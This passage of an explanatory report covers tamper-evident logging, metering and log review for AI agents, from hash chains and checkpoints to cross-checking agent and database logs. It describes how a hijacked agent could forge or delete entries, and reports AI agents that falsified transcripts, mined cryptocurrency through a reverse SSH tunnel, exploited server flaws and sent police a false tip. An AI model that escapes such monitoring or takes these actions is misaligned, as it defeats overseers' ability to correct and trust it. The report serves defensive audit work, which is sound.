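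The method uses a message authentication code (MAC), a tag calculated from an entry and a secret key. Nobody can produce the right tag without the key. The recorder tags each entry, derives the next key from the current one, and erases the current one:

tᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, mᵢ)

Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)

For Ortiz's task, the recorder tags the lookup with K₁ and the change with K₂. If the agent takes control at that point, it finds only K₃. It can forge the third entry and all later ones, but it cannot work backwards from K₃ to K₂, so it cannot change 2271 to 2217 in the second entry and produce a valid tag. An auditor who has kept K₁ on another machine can derive all the later keys and check every tag. The auditor must guard K₁, because anyone who obtained it could forge the whole log.

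*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that requires little computation. It also stops the intruder from reading the earlier entries and learning from them what the investigators already know.

The tags do not by themselves reveal that somebody has deleted the end of the log. If the agent removes the second and third entries, the first still has a valid tag. One remedy is to combine all the tags into a single running tag and overwrite it after each entry:

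Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ ⊕ tᵢ

The symbol ⊕ combines two binary numbers digit by digit. The agent would need T₁ to pass off the first entry as the whole log, but the recorder has overwritten T₁. The recorder must not keep the individual tags, because the agent could use them to work out T₁.

Linux users can already get a version of forward integrity. *Forward Secure Sealing for Audit Logs*, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, explains how the institute's Ghaf computing platform seals the standard Linux system log. Ghaf replaces the sealing key at intervals, destroys the old one, and checks the seals every hour and whenever the machine starts. Entries written since the latest seal are not yet protected.

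### Finding one entry among a million

To check an early entry against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor has to recalculate every later link. A hash tree makes this much faster. The recorder hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root.

Let a, b and c be the hashes of the three entries in Ortiz's task. An odd number of entries leaves one without a partner, and a common solution is to pair it with itself:

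root = H(H(a, b), H(c, c))

To show that the second entry belongs to the log, the wholesaler supplies the entry and two hashes, a and H(c, c). The auditor hashes the entry to get b, combines it with a, combines the result with H(c, c), and compares the final hash with the root. Each time the log doubles, the proof needs one more hash. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256.

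This would be useful if customer 2271 complained about a change to its credit limit. The wholesaler could show the customer the entry for that change and prove that it came from the log, without revealing any other customer's records. But the customer would need a root that the wholesaler could not have altered. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) assumes that the root is stored where an attacker cannot change it.

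### Checkpoints outside the system

A checkpoint is a copy of the latest hash or root, kept somewhere that neither the agent nor its administrators control. The wholesaler could email one to its outside accountants every hour. It could also use a timestamping service, a public blockchain, or a transparency log, which is an append-only register that issues a receipt for each entry. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest registering important records with several such services and checking that they agree, in case an attacker takes over one of them.

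Someone who seizes the log just before a checkpoint can rewrite everything since the previous one. The most that can be lost is therefore:

calls at risk = calls per minute × minutes between checkpoints

In the office with 200 employees, agents make 60,000 tool calls a day, or 125 a minute over eight hours. The last column of the table uses a price of $0.0023 per checkpoint on a low-cost blockchain network. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) calculated this price in *Agent Flight Recorder* from 100 test transactions and assumed fees.

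| Checkpoint | Calls at risk | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 7,500 | $0.02 |
| Every 10 minutes | 1,250 | $0.11 |
| Every minute | 125 | $1.10 |
| Every 10 calls (about 5 seconds) | 10 | $13.77 |

At the assumed fees, each checkpoint on the main Ethereum network would cost $6.89, or about $3,300 a day for one every minute. The wholesaler does not need a blockchain in any case. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one only for disputes between organisations that have not agreed in advance on a neutral party. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for internal audits.

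An agent that acts every few seconds can do a lot in an hour. *AuthGuard-R* suggests a checkpoint after every privileged action in high-risk uses, but only at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulation. A gateway could also hold a deletion request until the checkpoint is made, so that the request is on record before the agent can do any damage.

Erasing keys and publishing checkpoints work well together. After a takeover, the erased keys prevent the agent from rewriting recent entries, and the checkpoint limits how many it can delete. Neither can restore deleted entries, so the company also needs a second copy of the log. A checkpoint is only 32 bytes long, which is too short to hold the entries.

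Checkpoints also prevent a company from showing different people different versions of its log. Both versions could have perfect links, but only one could match the public checkpoint. But an operator could delay a checkpoint to gain time to edit the log, so somebody outside has to notice when one is late. *CUSTOS (2026)*, another design for protecting evidence, claims to detect only changes made after a checkpoint, and only while the signing key is safe.

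### What the protection costs

Agent Flight Recorder combines a hash chain, a hash tree and checkpoints in a program of about 1,500 lines. It makes one record for each tool call, covering the proposed action, the rules that applied, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It leaves out the model's reasoning text. After every 100 records, it builds a tree and combines the tree's root, M, with the previous checkpoint:

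Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

If somebody deletes a whole batch of 100, the next checkpoint no longer fits the one before.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the recorder on an Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. They simulated an agent making up to 10,000 calls with eight kinds of tool, and repeated each test 30 times. These are the times and sizes for one record in the largest test:

| Version | Typical time | Slowest 1% take at least | Size |
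|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20 µs | 31 µs | 272 bytes |
| Structured records | 6 µs | 10 µs | 476 bytes |
| With hash chain | 48 µs | 77 µs | 477 bytes |
| With hash tree | 49 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 bytes |
| With signed checkpoints | 48 µs | 30 ms | 512 bytes |

A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second and a millisecond (ms) is a thousandth. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the 48 microseconds as added time, but a plain log already takes 20, so the protection adds about 28. On 38 actions from real coding agents, the protection added about 14 microseconds. The slow cases come at the end of each batch, when the recorder builds the tree and signs the checkpoint. Their times do not include sending the checkpoint over the network, which the agent need not wait for.

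At 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per call, the office's 60,000 calls take about three seconds of computing and 31 megabytes of storage a day. These amounts are not a good reason to leave a log of tool calls unprotected.

The researchers also edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone revealed every edit and deletion except those of the final entry, which has no later link to break. Adding the tree revealed those too. Only the version with checkpoints could detect a second, internally consistent copy of the log. The researchers chose the attacks themselves, and they assumed that a copy of the log or a checkpoint survives outside the agent's reach.

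Recording every file that a command opens is much harder, because one tool call can open thousands. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a system built for this purpose. It records 68 kinds of system call on Linux, including those that open files, start programs and send data over a network.

Most such loggers put entries in a queue and write them to disk a moment later. An intruder who gains full control before the write can alter the entries that would show how they did it. Brown had the same worry in 1987 about the buffer in front of a write-once tape. Nitro tags each entry inside the operating system's kernel as soon as the event happens, then replaces the key used for the tag. It runs as small programs that Linux loads into the kernel after checking that they are safe, so the kernel itself does not have to be changed. Each processor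 core has its own keys and running tag, so the cores do not have to wait for one another.

Zhao and colleagues tested Nitro on virtual machines with 36 logical cores and 300 gigabytes of memory. They ran seven heavy workloads, including a simulated mail server, and repeated each 30 times. The table gives the share of log entries that each system lost at the heaviest load.

| System | Reveals tampering? | Entries lost |
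|---|---|---|
| eAudit | No | 0–4.9% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | Yes | 9.8–52% |
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31–98% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2.2% |

Adding the same cryptography to an existing fast logger made it lose many more entries, so the design of the whole logger matters as much as the choice of hash or tag. QuickLog2 added between 16% and 895% to the processor time of the programs it monitored. Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than competing systems under heavy loads and 2 to 10 times better with ordinary programs such as a web browser. The part of Nitro that runs outside the kernel used about 345 megabytes of memory. The team was testing its own system, but it has published the code and the tests.

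Even a 2% loss could matter with an agent, which might overload the machine on purpose to make an entry disappear. Nitro also cannot restore entries from a wiped disk, though it can reveal that somebody wiped it.

### Write-once storage and secure hardware

The modern equivalent of the write-once tape is a cloud storage service that prevents a file from being deleted or overwritten before a set date. *aiAuthZ* suggests keeping the chain's latest hash in such a service, and a company could store the whole log there too.

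Other systems use extra hardware. HardLog, described by Zhao and colleagues, sends chosen events to a small separate computer and makes the program that caused each event wait until the entry is safe. This leaves no queue of unsaved entries for an intruder to alter, but the waiting slows the machine.

Some processors can also run code in a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read or change, and a recorder can keep its keys there. The processor can sign a statement identifying the program running inside, so an outsider could check that the gateway was running the published version. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this as future work for Agent Flight Recorder. They note that a stolen signing key or a route around the gateway would still defeat it.

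### False and missing entries in a valid chain

None of this cryptography checks whether an entry was true when the recorder received it. Kelsey wrote in a 2006 email that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written" (quoted in Travis H., 2006, *Interesting bit of a quote*). OpenAI's agents made their transcripts show one command while the machine ran another. A hash chain would have preserved the false command unchanged.

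Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log kept by a coding agent's harness, then made the harness record false information. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

Entries can also go missing without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model requests several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 had logs with gaps of this or a similar kind, though each log appeared complete.

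*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating groups of agents, proposes that independent recorders number the entries on each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents. A gap in the numbers then shows that an entry is missing. This works only if every action on the channel goes through a recorder, because an action that takes another route never gets a number and so leaves no gap.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no cryptography over the agent's own entries can close this gap. (This is Yue Zhao, whereas Rui Zhao led the work on Nitro.) For the wholesaler, the argument goes as follows. Suppose the company claims that its agents changed only the customers that employees had named, and that the agents' log lists two changes, both correct. Two histories fit this log:

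- The agents made only those two changes, and the claim is true.
- The agents also made a third change, to a customer nobody had named, and left it out of the log. The claim is false.

The log and its hashes, signatures and checkpoints are identical in both cases. Any method that reads only these records must give the same answer in both, so it will be wrong in one unless it answers "undecidable". An independent record of every change would distinguish the two cases.

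One reliable record of a change to the wrong customer is enough to disprove the claim. To support it, the company needs a record that would have shown any such change, and has to check every change in it.

### Matching the agent's log with the database's

The customer database can supply that record if every change has to go through it and the agent cannot alter its log. Suppose the agent has taken over the point where the harness records tool calls. It changes customer 2271's credit limit, but the harness logs the call with the number 2217. The chain is valid and every checkpoint matches. Each night, a program compares the two logs:

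| Call | Agent's log | Database's log |
|---|---|---|
| 8812-1 | Read customer 2217 | Read customer 2217 |
| 8812-2 | Change customer 2217's limit to 5,000 | Change customer 2271's limit from 20,000 to 5,000 |

1. For each change in the agent's log, the program looks for the same change in the database's log. It finds no change to customer 2217.
2. For each change the agent's account made in the database, it looks for an entry in the agent's log. It finds none for customer 2271.
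3. Both unmatched entries have the call number 8812-2, so the program reports them as one call with two different customers.
4. An investigator looks up the customers. Customer 2217's limit is still 50,000 and customer 2271's is 5,000, which agrees with the database's log.
5. The investigator restores customer 2271's limit to 20,000, makes the change Ortiz asked for, and keeps both logs as evidence.

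Each log has to be checked against the other. Checking only the entries in the agent's log would miss changes the agent left out, and checking only the entries in the database's log would miss changes the agent invented.

A mismatch does not show who caused it. In one of Zhao's examples, a company's agent has a signed, valid log that lists three emails, while the mail gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao leaves the cause undecided until another record settles it, such as one identifying the program that connected to the gateway. For the wholesaler, the gateway's own entry for call 8812-2 could settle it. If that entry shows 2271, the number changed between the gateway and the agent's log.

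Some mismatches are harmless. If the database makes a change but its reply arrives too late, the agent's log will show a timeout and the database's log will show a success. The program should recognise such cases but still report any in which the agent then repeated the change.

Dai and colleagues measured how well two-way matching works. They kept a second log outside the harness, covering its traffic with the model and the programs it started. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 false logs that had passed the hash-chain check. The researchers then fixed their rules before testing 84 new runs with a different model. The comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and reported no invented text in the 84 unaltered logs. It reported missing entries in 15 of the unaltered logs, where SWE-agent had left real gaps.

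People and AI models did much worse when they had only the harness's log. In an earlier set of 115 altered logs, one AI model noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another noticed 85% but also flagged 42% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, noticed 37%.

The second log has to be close to where the action takes effect. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before either the model or the log received the result. The record of traffic with the model contained the same false result, so comparing it with the harness's log did not reveal the change. The separate record of programs showed that the test had ended with an error, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

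The company that runs the second log could also alter it, so Dai and colleagues retrieved the model supplier's own copies of 708 requests and replies, and all of them matched. The wholesaler could make the same check if its supplier keeps such copies, but the wholesaler's own administrators control its database, so somebody else should be in charge of that log.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz's design also relies on several parties keeping records. They acknowledge that it does not help if an outside service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties conspire. Matching records also does not cover actions that never reach an outside service, such as reading a file on the agent's own machine.

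If the agent makes its original mistake and records it accurately, the two logs will match, so the company would have to compare them with Ortiz's instruction to find the error.

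## Can metering and log review reveal misuse in time?

Metering and log review can reveal misuse, but often only after the harm is done. They work best when misuse changes how much an agent consumes or where it connects. A cloud firewall led one research team to discover that an agent it was training had been mining cryptocurrency. By contrast, when an AI model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder in July 2026, they did not hear of it for 81 days. When misuse is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, and someone has to spend time checking them.

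### Anderson's normal ranges

In its 1980 study, James P. Anderson Co. proposed a program that would learn each user's habits from the accounting records and report any session that departed from them. A session was one continuous use of the computer, such as a batch job or the time between logging in and logging out. The program would check when each session started, how long it lasted and which files it used.

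For people with regular habits, Anderson thought counting sessions in each quarter of the day was enough. This would reveal somebody using a day worker's account at night. He thought people with more varied habits needed an hourly count.

For the other measures, the program grouped a user's sessions that had used exactly the same programs and files, because Anderson expected them to resemble one another. It kept running totals for each group, from which it could work out the average and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values vary). It reported a session if a value x was too far from the average:

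|x − average| > 2.58 × standard deviation

Suppose a clerk's sessions with the customer file last 40 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The normal range is then 40 ± 25.8 minutes, so the program would report any session shorter than 14.2 minutes or longer than 65.8. It would also report any session that used a new combination of files.

Anderson wrote that values outside this range were in the "five percent range". If the values follow the usual bell curve, the correct figure is about 1%. But the program could apply the test to processor time, input and output, connection time and the amount of text sent to the terminal. If these four varied independently, about 4% of harmless sessions would fail at least one test:

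1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.04

The prototype also had fixed limits, based on many users, to catch sessions that would be unusual for anyone. It was designed to run once a day, so it could not have stopped a session in progress.

Anderson expected nearly all the reported sessions to be harmless and advised investigating a user further only if the odd behaviour continued. He had little hope of catching small misuse by authorised users, or of using outside measurements to detect a hidden user who controlled the operating system.

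### Denning's general model

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, developed a more general method in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), one that did not depend on a particular type of computer or attack. Each audit record identified who had acted, the action, its target, any error, the resources used and the time. The system would compare each record as it arrived with its profiles of normal use, rather than waiting for a daily run.

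Denning described several kinds of test. One set a fixed limit, such as a maximum number of failed passwords in a few minutes. Another used the average and standard deviation, as Anderson had. Others considered several measures together or checked whether an action was unlikely given the previous one. This last test would flag an agent that normally looks up a customer before changing a credit limit but starts making changes without the lookup.

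She also used a mathematical rule that holds for any distribution of values, not just a bell curve. Under this rule, at most 1/d² of the values can be more than d standard deviations from the average. For Anderson's 2.58, the limit is 1/2.58², or about 15%. A measure that doesn't follow a bell curve could therefore set off far more false alarms than the bell curve predicts.

Denning left open whether such a system could detect most intrusions before they did serious damage.

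### What can be measured outside the agent's reach?

Scherr could erase the record of his machine time at MIT because his code could access the total. An agent's meter should therefore run on a system that the agent does not control.

| Quantity | Who can measure it | Misuse it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model text | The model's supplier | Long work that nobody requested |
| Processor time | The company that hosts the machine | Mining cryptocurrency or guessing passwords |
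| Network traffic | A firewall or proxy on another machine | Copying files out or contacting an unknown address |
| Spending | The bank or payment service | Purchases that nobody requested |

An agent that takes full control of its virtual machine normally still cannot change the host's figures for processor time, but it may be able to avoid a meter. If it finds another customer's key to a model, it can charge its use of the model to that customer, and its own total will look normal. The accounts will still balance, unlike those that alerted Stoll at Berkeley, so the other customer has to notice the extra cost.

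Meters also miss misuse that consumes very little, such as a single short command that deletes a database.

### Alarms and hard limits

An alarm tells somebody about a problem, while a hard limit stops the agent. Bishop similarly distinguished "informative" auditing, which only reports, from "responsive" auditing, which also changes how the system behaves. His example of responsive auditing is a login program that waits xⁿ seconds after the nth failed attempt. If x is 2, the wait after the tenth failure is 1,024 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The delay slows password guessing even if nobody reads the log.

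Delays in responding to an alarm matter more with an agent than with a person at a terminal. If an agent makes a tool call every five seconds and a reviewer takes ten minutes to respond, the agent can make 120 more calls in the meantime. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, too quickly for a reviewer to respond to an alarm.

A hard limit also stops legitimate work. Suppose the wholesaler's 200 employees give their agents 4,000 tasks a day, and each task uses about two cents' worth of model text, for a normal total of $80. A limit of 50 cents a task leaves plenty of room for difficult tasks, but all the tasks together could still cost $2,000. The company could add a daily limit of $160 for the whole office, but it would still need the limit on each task, because otherwise a single faulty agent could use up the daily amount and stop everyone else's work.

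The check has to come before each call. If the supplier adds the cost only afterwards, calls already in progress can exceed the limit:

largest overrun = calls in progress × highest cost of a call

With 200 calls in progress that could cost up to ten cents each, the overrun could reach $20.

Limits can apply to other totals, such as the number of customer records an agent reads in a day. Surapani and colleagues name "aggregation bounds" as one of the two main unresolved gaps in controlling what agents may do.

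Where the limit takes effect also matters. Bishop pointed out that a separate audit machine can alert a person without involving the computer it monitors. To change that computer's behaviour, however, it has to send the computer a message, and an attacker there may interfere with the response. The model's supplier or the gateway should therefore enforce an agent's spending limit, since a message asking the harness to stop would be less reliable if the agent had already taken it over.

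### Why is an agent's normal use hard to define?

Anderson's method assumes that people use computers in regular patterns. He acknowledged that if a user normally works at every hour of every day, the program cannot detect use at an unusual time. Agents that respond to timers and automatic messages may well work at all hours.

The files an agent uses are also a poor guide to misuse, because it may open a different set each time it receives the same instruction. A program that reported every new combination of files might report most of the agent's tasks.

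Varied tasks also widen the normal range. The table applies Anderson's 2.58 standard deviations to two agents with made-up costs.

| Agent's work | Average cost of a task | Standard deviation | Alarm above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing credit limits | $0.02 | $0.005 | $0.033 |
| Any office request | $0.50 | $1.00 | $3.08 |

If someone tricked the credit-limit agent into doing a dollar's worth of other work, the cost would be 50 times its average and would set off an alarm. The same work would be well within the general agent's normal range. The company could solve this by keeping a separate profile for each kind of task, but the agent shouldn't classify its own tasks, because it might label an unauthorised job as one that usually costs a lot.

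An agent's behaviour can also change suddenly when a company installs a new model or edits the standing instructions, which makes the old profile out of date. Anderson's prototype applied only its fixed limits to a user without a history, so a new version of an agent would get the weakest checks while nobody yet knew how it behaved.

The prototype also added each session to the user's history after testing it, even if it had reported the session as abnormal. Misuse that continued long enough would therefore widen the normal range until the program stopped reporting it. For agents, a company could add a reported session to the history only after a reviewer has cleared it.

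### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes a case in which a record outside the agent's reach exposed misuse. The team was using reinforcement learning to train ROME, a model for agents that write and run code. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training favours the behaviour that scores well.

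The team held an urgent meeting after Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. These included attempts to reach resources on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network rule or an outside intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular times and in several training runs.

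The team then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with its own system measurements and training records. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs contained the tool calls that had started the traffic.

The agent had used some of the processors (GPUs) assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a "reverse SSH tunnel" to an outside address. Such a tunnel starts from inside a network and lets an outside computer send commands back through it, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections will not stop it. Neither the mining nor the tunnel was part of the agent's tasks or needed to complete them.

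The firewall alerted the team to the problem but could not identify the agent as the cause. The model's logs showed the cause, but the team checked them for it only after the firewall's alerts. The team connected the alerts to the logs by matching their times, which would have been much harder if the clocks had been as far apart as those at Berkeley.

Metering processor use might not have revealed the mining, because training keeps GPUs busy anyway. The network traffic was much better evidence, since ordinary training tasks did not require the servers to contact a mining service.

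*Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to side effects of reinforcement learning. Its account of the incident omits the number of episodes, the amount of GPU time and how long the mining lasted, so it doesn't show how much the firewall's alerts prevented. The violations recurred while the team was still looking for the cause, so the alerts did not end the problem at once.

### One real alarm in a hundred

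Suppose that a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and that 10 of them involve misuse. Its detector flags 99% of the sessions with misuse and 1% of the harmless ones:

real alarms = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

false alarms = 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are real = 9.9 ÷ 1,009.8 ≈ 1%

The detector misses almost nothing, but only about one in 100 of its alarms is real. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, reviewing one day's alarms takes 168 hours, or a full day's work for 21 people.

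| Change to the example | Alarms per day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,010 | 1% |
| The detector flags all misuse | 1,010 | 1% |
| It flags only 0.1% of harmless sessions | 110 | 9% |
| It flags only 0.01% of harmless sessions | 20 | 50% |
| A second, equally good detector must agree | 20 | 50% |
| Misuse occurs in 1,000 sessions | 1,980 | 50% |

Detecting more misuse hardly improves the result, because the false alarms come from the 99,990 harmless sessions. A second detector helps a great deal, but only if it makes its mistakes on different sessions. Two tests of how much model text an agent used would probably both flag the same long but harmless task. A test of network traffic is less likely to flag that task.

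A company can also focus its reviews where misuse is more likely. Anderson expected a security office to follow 50 to 100 cases at a time, some chosen at random and others because the person had a sensitive job. For an agent, the equivalent of a sensitive job might be the ability to send money or delete data. Focusing on such agents reduces false alarms but leaves the others with less supervision.

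Misuse is sometimes common. Most of the agents already using the message board in OpenAI's July test joined the attack on Hugging Face, so nearly every alarm about that group would have been real. The share of alarms that are real therefore depends on how often agents misbehave, which a company may not know until it has reviewed many sessions.

### Who reads the record?

Anderson found that when computer centres kept audit trails at all, the trails were rarely complete and "almost never geared to the needs of the security officers". SMF also produced an overwhelming amount of data, much of it useless for security.

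He proposed a second program to help an officer follow up a report. The officer would choose a user, job, file or device and a period of time, and the program would list everything relevant in order. His work on the prototype had convinced him that the records of one session should appear together, separate from other people's. Someone investigating the change to customer 2271 would want all the entries for task 8812 in one place, including those from the gateway and the database.

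Most sessions never set off an alarm, and a company can only check a small sample of them by hand. In the example with 100,000 sessions a day, reading a random 1% means reading 1,000. The chance of including at least one of the 10 cases of misuse is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

If misuse continues at the same rate for 30 days, there will be 300 cases, and the chance that random checks catch at least one rises to 95%. Random checks are therefore a reasonable way to find a persistent problem within a month, but they will usually miss a single harmful act.

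### The false tip in Philadelphia

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described such acts by Claude models during tests and the company's own work. The models had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
- worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee
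- used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. It withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't easily check that assessment.

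Philadelphia's police department said it had received one false submission. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 the model filled in a form on the department's website for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case.

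*Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7. The police then found it in the website's records. The harm was small because the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them. But the spam filter could not show that an AI model had sent it.

Most of the delay seems to have come before Anthropic knew about the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after the model submitted it. If so, Anthropic notified the police less than three weeks after discovering it.

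None of the meters would have helped much, because the form contained little text and a model told to try tasks on random web pages would be expected to fill in forms. A profile of its normal use would probably have included many similar actions. The harm came from the form's content and who received it. A gateway that held all submissions to police and other government websites for a person's approval could have stopped this one before it was sent.

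### Can AI models review the logs?

AI models can read far more than people can. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for break-ins by Anthropic's own models that eventually covered about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 years of full-time work.

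The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This is some evidence that the method works, although known cases are an easier test than unknown ones. Some incidents also gave the reviewer more than one chance to detect them. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

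An earlier search failed to find a break-in. Before announcing the first three incidents on July 30, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the models could have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts recorded a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unrecognised for about seven months.

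The transcripts were available, but no person or program had examined them for this problem. Tampering did not cause the delay, since Claude had not tried to conceal anything. According to Anthropic, Claude had even tried to stop the task in some of the incidents.

Anthropic has since added a faster check, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, monitors for agents that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. Combining an alarm with a hard limit in this way makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one ends a legitimate task. At the 1% rate in the earlier example, about 1,000 harmless sessions would end early every day. That may be acceptable in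 a test of hacking skills, but less so in an office where employees are waiting for the results.

Several people reading the same transcript may notice different things, but copies of one model may all make the same mistake. The AI reviewers of OpenAI's transcripts, for example, often accepted the agent's point of view. A reviewer based on a different model may make different mistakes, and one that first sees only the user's instruction and the tool calls reads less of the agent's own justification, which could mislead it.

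A company can measure some of these mistakes by planting examples of misuse among the transcripts. If the AI reviewer finds 90 of 100 planted examples, it probably finds about 90% of misuse that closely resembles them. People also need to read a random sample of the sessions the reviewer judged harmless, because the company can plant only the kinds of misuse it has thought of.
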